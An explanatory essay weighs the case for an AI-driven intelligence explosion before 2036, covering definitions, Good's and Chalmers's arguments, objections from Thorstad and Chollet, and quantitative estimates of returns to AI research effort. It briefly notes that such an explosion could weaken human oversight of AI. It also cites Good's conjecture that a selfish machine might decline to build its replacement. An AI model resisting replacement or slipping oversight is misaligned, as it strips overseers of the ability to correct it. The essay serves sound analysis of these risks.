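# Will There Be an Intelligence Explosion in the Next Decade, and How Disorderly Would the Transition Be?

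## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI systems. Advances that would have taken years arrive in months. The idea dates from the 1960s and remained speculative for decades. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them, and one of those companies, OpenAI, was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These developments have given practical importance to the questions of whether an intelligence explosion is likely by the end of 2036 and how disorderly the transition to much more capable AI would be.

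Whether governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion depends on how likely it is and how disorderly it would be. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that an explosion could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades. It would also leave less time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, weaken human oversight of AI systems, and erode the checks that states, companies and branches of government hold on one another. Because progress would outrun ordinary policymaking, governments would have to prepare in advance. But the preparations have drawbacks whether or not an explosion happens. Rules that slow AI research also delay its benefits, and a badly drafted rule could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

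### How companies build and improve AI models

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training is the search for good values of those settings. To train a language model, a computer has the network predict each next word in an enormous amount of text and slightly adjusts the settings to improve the predictions. Further training on human ratings, or on tasks with checkable answers, turns the model into an assistant or an agent that carries out a task over many steps. The company that developed the model then runs it for users, a process engineers call inference.

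Researchers improve a model mostly by changing the training recipe and training again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how they design a possible improvement, write tests of the model's performance, build the infrastructure to try the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to the main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. Most of this work is incremental. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that large ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Here, "AI research" means all of this work, including the engineering.

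All of it uses computing power, or compute. Training compute builds a model, experimental compute tests ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, whether for paying customers or as research assistants inside the company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent went on the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. These are shares of money. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the actual calculations. A company that acquired a million AI researchers would still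 need chips to test their ideas.

Better methods can substitute for more chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model that took 1,000 units of compute to train last year takes 250 this year, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, measured by the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites rates of about threefold a year over the past decade and perhaps sixfold for recent models, and points out that such gains have much the same effect as adding chips.

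Developers can use such a gain to do the same things more cheaply or to build more capable systems. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, contrasts OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly reduced cost, with the step to GPT-4, which could do more. Gains in capability usually matter more and are much harder to measure. Nobody has a good figure, for example, for how much progress it took to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Most of the numbers in the debate about an intelligence explosion measure efficiency, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that a model of efficiency alone describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of AI workers keeps growing but none of them becomes more intelligent.

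In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If adding one per cent more researchers yields half a per cent more improvements a month, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises monthly improvements by only about 41 per cent, since 2<sup>0.5</sup> is about 1.41.

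### Three definitions

People who argue about an intelligence explosion do not always mean the same event. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". This definition does not specify the mechanism or whether humans still take part.

Cunningham and colleagues instead use self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without growth in human researchers or computing power. Their test uses elasticities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems two per cent more capable, and that a one per cent gain in capability raises the rate of new improvements by 0.3 per cent. The strength of this loop is the product of the two elasticities, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Past discoveries also affect later ones directly, by opening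 new paths or using up the easy ideas. If that elasticity is 0.5, the total is 1.1.

The threshold is one because improvement is measured relative to the level already reached. With a total of 1.1, a doubling of efficiency multiplies the flow of improvements by 2<sup>1.1</sup>, or about 2.14, so percentage growth speeds up by about 7 per cent. With a total of 0.9, it would slow by about as much. Much of the literature expresses the same balance as a single number, the returns to research effort, r. Growth passes the test if it accelerates at all, even if its rate rises by only a few per cent a year.

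The third and most demanding definition, from Cunningham and colleagues, reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. For example, if the first doubling takes twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The definition is mathematically clear, but it describes an event that will not happen. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes it will, and Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems typically bends into an S-shaped curve long before that point.

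The infinity definition also has a subtler problem. Ord considers the equation dA/dt = A log A, where A is capability and t is time. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises as A rises, so progress accelerates for ever, but A is finite at every date. The total elasticity falls towards one but always stays above it. A world on that path would have self-sustaining acceleration and, before long, an overwhelming pace of change, but under the infinity definition it would not have an intelligence explosion.

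From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the meaning that Chan and colleagues give it: an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. People living through one could notice it, and the definition is based on the loss of time to respond, which makes the matter urgent. But the definition is vague, and Chan and colleagues concede that an exact test remains to be worked out. Ten times the ordinary pace would fit a year's progress into about five weeks, which is an explosion on any reading, while twice the pace would fit two years' progress into one, which is not an explosion.

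At least one prominent forecast falls in the grey area between these cases. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the feedback loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. Ten years in one clearly qualifies as an intelligence explosion, but three is borderline, so two forecasters who expect the same future could report quite different probabilities of an "explosion" depending on how they classify it.

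Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Ord uses it for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work and the gains soon taper off. The broader sense is more useful because it leaves open whether progress accelerates.

### Hard cases

Suppose that coding agents make every AI researcher twice as productive, and that the effect then stops growing. The pace of progress doubles once and stays there. This is recursive self-improvement, and it fits two years of progress into one, but it is not an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect episodes like this, which they call growth spurts. AI is likely to speed up some parts of model-building much more than others, and some of the parts it speeds up have little room for improvement. If the low-level programs that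 run the chips already reach 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. During a spurt, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration may hold for a while and then stop holding.

Fully automating AI research would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good supposed in 1965 that it must. Forethought gives a simple counterexample in which AI does all the research and progress still slows down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Ideas are now harder to find, so the next doubling takes six papers, which the two researchers need three months to write. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers need four and a half months to write.

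AI progress that later slows down can still start fast. Forethought put the doubling time of AI software at about six months in 2025 and guessed that it might fall to a month or two when AI systems take over the research. If the first doubling then took one month and each later one took 35 per cent longer than the last, four doublings would take less than seven months, compared with two years at the old pace. That would count as a brief intelligence explosion, although all the acceleration would have happened on the way to full automation. Full automation of AI research therefore neither establishes nor rules out an intelligence explosion, which depends on how much the pace rose beforehand and how it changes afterwards.

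The remaining case is an acceleration confined to coding and mathematics. The feedback loop needs only the capabilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow", as distinct from the "broad" capabilities that raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could advance quickly wherever a computer can check an answer quickly, while messier kinds of work advance slowly for lack of data. Cunningham and colleagues think this uneven progress is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. There are already signs of it. Among the achievements of 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs. A large enough narrow acceleration would be an explosion in the fields it covered but not in AI as a whole, so any claim that an explosion has begun should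 specify the fields.

### The three loops

AI could contribute to its own progress through three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and code used to build their successors, which run on the same chips. In the chip-design loop, they design better chips. In the production loop, AI systems and the robots they direct manufacture more chips and robots. The software and chip-design loops have already begun, though people are still involved. Developers routinely use AI tools to write training code, generate training data and design hardware architectures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

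Software is the fastest route to an intelligence explosion. As Chan and colleagues point out, an improved AI system can go back to work on AI research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically waits on years of manufacturing and construction. An improvement that requires a new frontier training run may have to wait three months or more, but that is still much faster than hardware. Most of the argument about the coming decade therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Such an explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, because neither extra chips nor extra people are available to raise the pace. Many proposed safeguards would also miss it because, as Forethought observes, most proposals for governing AI rely on monitoring computer hardware, which would barely change.

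### Explosion and disorder

Whether an intelligence explosion happens is a separate question from how disorderly the transition is. A transition is disorderly if capabilities change faster than institutions, defences and oversight can adjust, which can happen without an explosion. Anthropic describes a future in which AI progress stalls at its mid-2026 level and the world still changes a great deal. In the first weeks of one of its security projects, an AI model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the difficulty in cyber defence shifted from finding flaws to repairing them fast enough. Those flaws would have needed repair even if AI progress had stopped then.

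Conversely, an explosion could leave daily life fairly undisturbed, at least for some time. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. A single company might make several years' worth of progress in its data centres over one winter, while the results reach hospitals and factories slowly and under supervision. There might also be neither an explosion nor much disorder, if AI turns out to be what some writers call a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and arriving slowly enough for societies to adapt. Or an explosion might be disorderly. If it sped up the design of viruses and vaccines alike, a virus would spread by itself, while somebody would have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time.

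The two questions are still connected. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that a faster transition would have higher costs, in labour markets for example, and that laws and regulators would lag further behind. An explosion therefore makes disorder more likely, but disorder could also occur without one, so the probability of an explosion can't be used as the probability of disorder.

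## The argument that machines would design better machines

The argument for an intelligence explosion is older than almost all of the technology it concerns. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates the design loop itself to 1959, when Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, wrote of setting a good enough machine to design an even better one. The version that people quote is a single paragraph from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Written out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

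1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So once there is an ultraintelligent machine, there will be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 compares the machine with human designers, but step 4 depends on a comparison with the machine itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies that comparison in *The Singularity* (2010). If humans built the first ultraintelligent machine, then any machine better than humans can design is also better than that first one. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so there is a sequence of ever better machines.

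But each machine can be better than the last without the total improvement ever becoming large. Suppose, using Chalmers's numbers, that the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human makers, the second is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third improves on the second by 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the humans. If each generation instead adds 10 per cent, the forty-ninth machine is over a hundred times as intelligent as they are. Good's paragraph gives no reason to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones.

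### Chalmers and the premise that carries the weight

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to identify the faulty part. In this vocabulary, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than anyone. AI++ outstrips the cleverest person by as wide a margin as that person outstrips a mouse. The premises, with Chalmers's rather cautious dates, are these:

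1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow AI within decades.
3. AI++ will follow AI+ within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban, or lack of interest. Good (1962) had already noticed one defeater, that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. Chalmers deliberately keeps the term narrow, because if defeaters included anything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be nearly trivial.

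The qualification matters for a forecast because Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will decide against building the next system. A forecast of what will happen by 2036 has to account for such decisions, and also for timing. A forty-year progression from AI+ to AI++ would confirm Chalmers's conclusion but would not be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here.

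The step from AI to AI+ is fairly easy to grant. Engineers can nearly always improve a program or a training method soon after it first works, and it would be odd if that stopped exactly at the human level. The step from AI+ to AI++ is much harder to grant because it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that each gain in intelligence yields a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. This assumption rules out the shrinking series, and Chalmers considers it the most crucial in the argument.

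The thesis might need to hold for only a hundred or so steps. It could also apply to an ability other than intelligence, such as programming, as long as that ability can be used to improve itself and the abilities people care about rise along with it.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument that shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this explosion, presumably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers allows that designing AI may differ from teaching in this respect. He also expresses mild disappointment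 that none of the 26 commentaries on his original article focused on the thesis.

### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), frames the thesis as a question about investment. An AI system can work on obtaining more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and each of these lets it do more work, which it can reinvest. He calls this yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

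Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction grows when k is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. On 2 December 1942 k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

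The same multiplication factor, k, can therefore produce growth rates that differ more than a thousandfold, depending on how long each round takes, so good returns on AI research would not by themselves make an explosion fast. A constant k also gives a constant doubling time, whereas self-sustaining acceleration requires each doubling to come sooner than the last.

Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI by the value of k they imply. If k is below 1, there is a "fizzle", because most interesting problems demand exponentially more computation for each further step and reinvested effort soon yields almost no progress. If k is far above 1, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky leans towards this second view, partly because humans could never reinvest in their own hardware. They benefited from farming, science and computers, but could not use those gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons.

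Yudkowsky attributes an intermediate view to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. In this view, so many contributors drive progress that no single AI system could add more than a small part of it. AI would gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy as it became cheaper and took over more of the work. Growth could still become fast. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. The dispute is mainly about whether one system could get far ahead of everyone else.

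Hanson's point is strong against a lone machine in an economy of billions of people, but weaker against a company that runs many copies of one system, because those copies should be compared with the thousands of researchers at frontier companies. Those companies still depend on outside chipmakers and published research, however, which an AI workforce inside one company would not replace.

### Objections to the growth premise

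The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticizes the proportionality thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* ("singularity" is another name for the intelligence explosion). Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that Turing, who was seemingly only slightly better at design than an average person, produced a computer, which the average person would not have done. Thorstad replies that this is one moment, very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but bad at designing computers. These criticisms succeed and leave the thesis with very little support in Chalmers's article.

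Thorstad argues that growth of this kind usually slows because ideas get harder to find, physical limits intervene, and one component that doesn't improve can hold back everything else. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Extrapolation is also a poor guide. A model published in 1960 extended the trend of the time and projected that the human population would become infinite by 2026.

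Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. This objection is weaker than it looks because the usual chess rating scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had conceded a version of the problem, since any measure on which intelligence explodes can be rescaled into one on which it doesn't. Measuring the pace of AI research avoids part of this problem.

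The best answer to the rest is that Thorstad is arguing against growth sustained until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is more than an intelligence explosion requires. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Progress at ten times the ordinary pace would still be an intelligence explosion, even if a limit at that speed ruled out a runaway process. Harder ideas slow research down, but a growing number of researchers speeds it up, so the difficulty of the ideas cannot settle the matter alone.

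François Chollet, who created the programming tool Keras, objected on different grounds in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes the essay at length. Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, tools, education and a culture as well as a brain, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago could do little with the gift. He says civilisation will build superhuman AI over a long time, but no single AI system will be able to build its own superior, just as no single human can. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish individual intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

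Yudkowsky's reply relies heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Human knowledge of Go was also the product of a civilisation, built up from a vast record of games and passed from masters to pupils, and the program overtook it in three days. Large groups can also be surprisingly inefficient. Garry Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of opponents, who coordinated online under the lead of four chess masters. The Go example is only partly convincing as a guide to AI research, because a win in Go can be checked immediately against the rules, whereas an AI researcher has to run experiments on scarce chips to find out whether an idea works.

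Chollet also points out that feedback loops are everywhere. Better robots help manufacture better robots, and money makes money, yet bottlenecks and counter-reactions keep such systems to linear or S-shaped growth. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially. That refutes Chollet's general rule, though steady exponential growth does not mean the growth rate is rising. Yudkowsky largely agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames human bureaucracy, which is a weak answer to Chollet's best evidence.

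Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply over what holds AI research back, and neither had measurements to support his view. Chollet asserts that human brains were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky guesses that AI progress might speed up fiftyfold if researchers thought a thousand times faster but had no better access to physical experiments.

### A workforce that can be copied

If invention is the work of a crowd with good tools, as Chollet says, a lone genius machine would not speed up progress much. The modern argument instead relies on many machines working as that crowd. Chan and colleagues describe how AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at the work, and how that workforce then produces AI systems that enlarge it further.

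Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The division is then:

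10<sup>13</sup> ÷ (5 × 10<sup>5</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers. The figure would be 2 million if a researcher-day took ten times as many tokens, and 200 million if it took a tenth as many.

The estimate assumes that AI systems match top human experts at AI research. They did not yet do so in September 2026, when GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers could complete. The estimate also assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's and would use all of OpenAI's inference compute, leaving none for paying customers. If they cost ten times as much to run, and the company gave them a tenth of its inference compute, the central figure would fall to 200,000 and the low one to 20,000, which would still be a large addition to a staff in the thousands.

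The output of 20 million researchers is far less certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they replaced 2,000 people, a 10,000-fold increase in labour. Improvements would arrive 100 times as fast if the elasticity of improvements with respect to labour were 0.5, but only about 2.5 times as fast if it were 0.1. Nobody has observed an elasticity staying constant over such a range. Copies may duplicate one another's work or queue for the same chips to run experiments. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not substitute for one genius.

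As evidence that the effect would be large, they observe that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that having ten times as many would help as much. A restaurant with ten cooks would struggle if it lost nine, but hiring ninety more would help less because they would all have to share the same stove.

The second part of the mechanism is the growth of this workforce. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, although part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. At those rates, a fixed budget would buy a hundred times as many AI workers after roughly eight months to two years. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow as much.

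This feedback loop is hard to deny. But engineers have long designed computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, and chip research still became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, according to a figure Thorstad cites. Measurements are needed to tell whether the loop in AI research is strong enough to overcome the same tendency.

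## Whether more research effort can outrun diminishing returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. For nearly half a century, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so took more and more people. The economists found the same trend nearly everywhere they looked, including crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

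Falling output per researcher need not rule out an intelligence explosion, as the chip figures show. Between 1971 and 2014 research effort doubled about four times, while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of density. In the whole American economy, according to the article's 2017 working-paper version, a doubling of effort produced only about 0.3 of a doubling in productivity. Ideas were running out more slowly in chips than in most of the economy, and Bloom and colleagues explain that output per researcher fell so fast there because the industry added researchers faster than any other part of the economy did.

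Chip density nevertheless grew at a steady rate of about 35 per cent a year. The industry had to hire and train more chip designers, because doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the number of people designing chips. If AI systems did all AI research, better software would itself enlarge the research workforce. Progress would then speed up only if the workforce grew faster than the problems got harder.

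### The condition for acceleration

Economists commonly model this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. E is research effort, measured in equivalent human researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of improvements with respect to effort. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is below 1, some of the added researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The equation leaves out compute and data.

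Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = A<sup>−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. To keep growth steady, E<sup>λ</sup> has to rise as fast as A<sup>β</sup>, so each doubling of effort supports λ/β doublings of quality. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. When quality and effort have both been growing at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from years in which humans did all the work.

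Full automation adds a link from A back to E. Suppose first that better software only makes AI systems cheaper to run. When the cost halves, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is exactly proportional to A. Now suppose that better software only makes training more efficient, so that the same chips produce a more capable model. Then E is proportional to A only if a model trained with twice the effective compute does the work of twice as many researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Granting it, E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes:

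(1/A) dA/dt = k<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Each doubling of quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is larger than β, r and this factor are both above 1, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls with each doubling. If r is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at regular intervals. This is the same threshold as the total elasticity of one that Cunningham and colleagues use, because the exponent on A in dA/dt is now 1 + λ − β.

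In Forethought's example, AI does all the research but progress still slows, because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last while the workforce only doubles. That gives an r of about 0.63. If each doubling instead took 1.5 times as many papers as the last, research would still get harder, but r would be about 1.7, and successive doublings would take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month.

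Forethought suggests that people might hold progress near the point where r equals 1 by putting up barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Without such adjustments, an r of exactly 1 would seem too unlikely a coincidence to worry about.

### Estimates from the history of software

Forethought's March 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, drew on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The median estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. Central estimates in other areas ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Eth and Davidson then allowed for kinds of progress that these figures leave out and arrived at a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and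 2 for the case where the stock of chips stops growing, and concluded that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely" if people did not prevent it. The final range extends well to either side of 1, and the adjustments in both directions were guesses.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and software quality by estimates of how fast training efficiency had improved. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values below 1.

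These results are closely related, so they confirm each other less than they appear to. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, took their statistical method from another Epoch AI study, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). An error in the shared approach would affect all the results.

Computer chess has much better data than any of the three fields. Programmers have been improving the chess engine Stockfish and measuring its strength since 2013, which gave Erdil and colleagues 255 data points. They converted the gains in strength into savings in computing time and compared these with the number of tests the project ran each day. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is below 1, the threshold for acceleration, but only by slightly more than one standard error, so it does not rule out acceleration. Chess is also an imperfect guide to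 AI research, partly because the number of tests is closer to a measure of experimental compute than of labour.

Ho and Whitfill also sketched an estimate that avoids counting papers. They took OpenAI's research input to be a mixture of compute, growing about 3.7-fold a year, and staff, growing about 2.3-fold, and gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it accounted for about two-thirds of research spending. They put the growth of software quality at threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1, so:

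r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Measuring research effort by one company's resources instead of a field's papers therefore lowers r from well above the threshold to just below it. Neither measure is clearly better, and the gap between the two results suggests how little we can conclude from the historical record.

### From r to a number of months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how quickly an explosion could build. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39 and λ − β 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

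For the pace to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log<sub>2</sub>(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from the pace that human researchers had achieved and leaves out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers join them. If such a jump cut the first doubling to one month, the same nine doublings would take less than four months.

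When r is below 1, the same formula makes each doubling take longer than the last. Swapping the two exponents, so that λ is 1.01 and β is 1.40, lowers r to 0.72. The first doubling still takes 4.5 months, but the second takes 5.9, the third 7.7, and the ninth more than three years. After 17 months, software would be about seven times as good as at the start, compared with several hundred times in the original example, and its growth rate would be less than half the initial rate.

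The table shows the formula's results for these two cases and three others. In every case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings make software 512 times as good.

| Case | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three AI fields | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 months | 11 times |
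| Same r, both exponents halved | 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 25 months | 3.4 times |
| Break-even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 months | unchanged |
| Computer chess | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 52 months | 0.6 times |
| Average with the exponents exchanged | 1.01 | 1.40 | 0.72 | 1.31 | 151 months | 0.09 times |

The second row shows a weakness in the 17-month figure. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but the speed depends on the difference between them. Halving both leaves r unchanged but lengthens the time needed for a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 32. Historical data are bad at separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues show that when effort and quality both grow steadily, the data reveal only the ratio. In the record for the American economy, the two series move together so closely that 67 years of observations contain about as much information on the separate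 exponents as three independent observations would.

The estimate of 1.40 for λ is also probably too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the flow of improvements by 2.6, as if each new researcher made all the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, which would put λ below 1. So even if r is 1.39, the acceleration would probably take longer than 17 months to build, unless automation began with a large jump.

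With r at 0.83, as in the chess row, progress would slow so gradually that after four years it would still run at more than half its initial pace. Anyone watching AI over that period would have trouble telling whether r was 0.83 or 1.

### What could bias the estimates

The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort, because much of the work of building models never leads to a paper and ideas spread between fields. For example, many language models use "residual connections", which let information skip past layers of the network, an idea that owes much to computer vision. Counting only language papers would miss that work, but counting all vision papers would include many that never helped language models.

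An undercount matters only if the missing effort grew at a different rate from the rest. Suppose software quality doubled three times while the effort in one field doubled twice, which gives an r of 1.5. If the wider community that produced those gains had doubled only once, the true r would be 3. Ho and Whitfill suspect that their OpenAI figures understate r in this way, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. But academic ideas may be of little use to a frontier company if nobody has shown that they work at large scale.

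This difficulty goes beyond AI. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the American productivity data from Bloom and colleagues, they could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical confidence, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity growth. Hardly anyone believes that research has no effect, but the result means that even the standard evidence for diminishing returns relies on a prior belief that the researchers counted are the ones whose work affects productivity growth.

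The measure of software quality is also weak. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field of AI, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. They note that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have accelerated progress.

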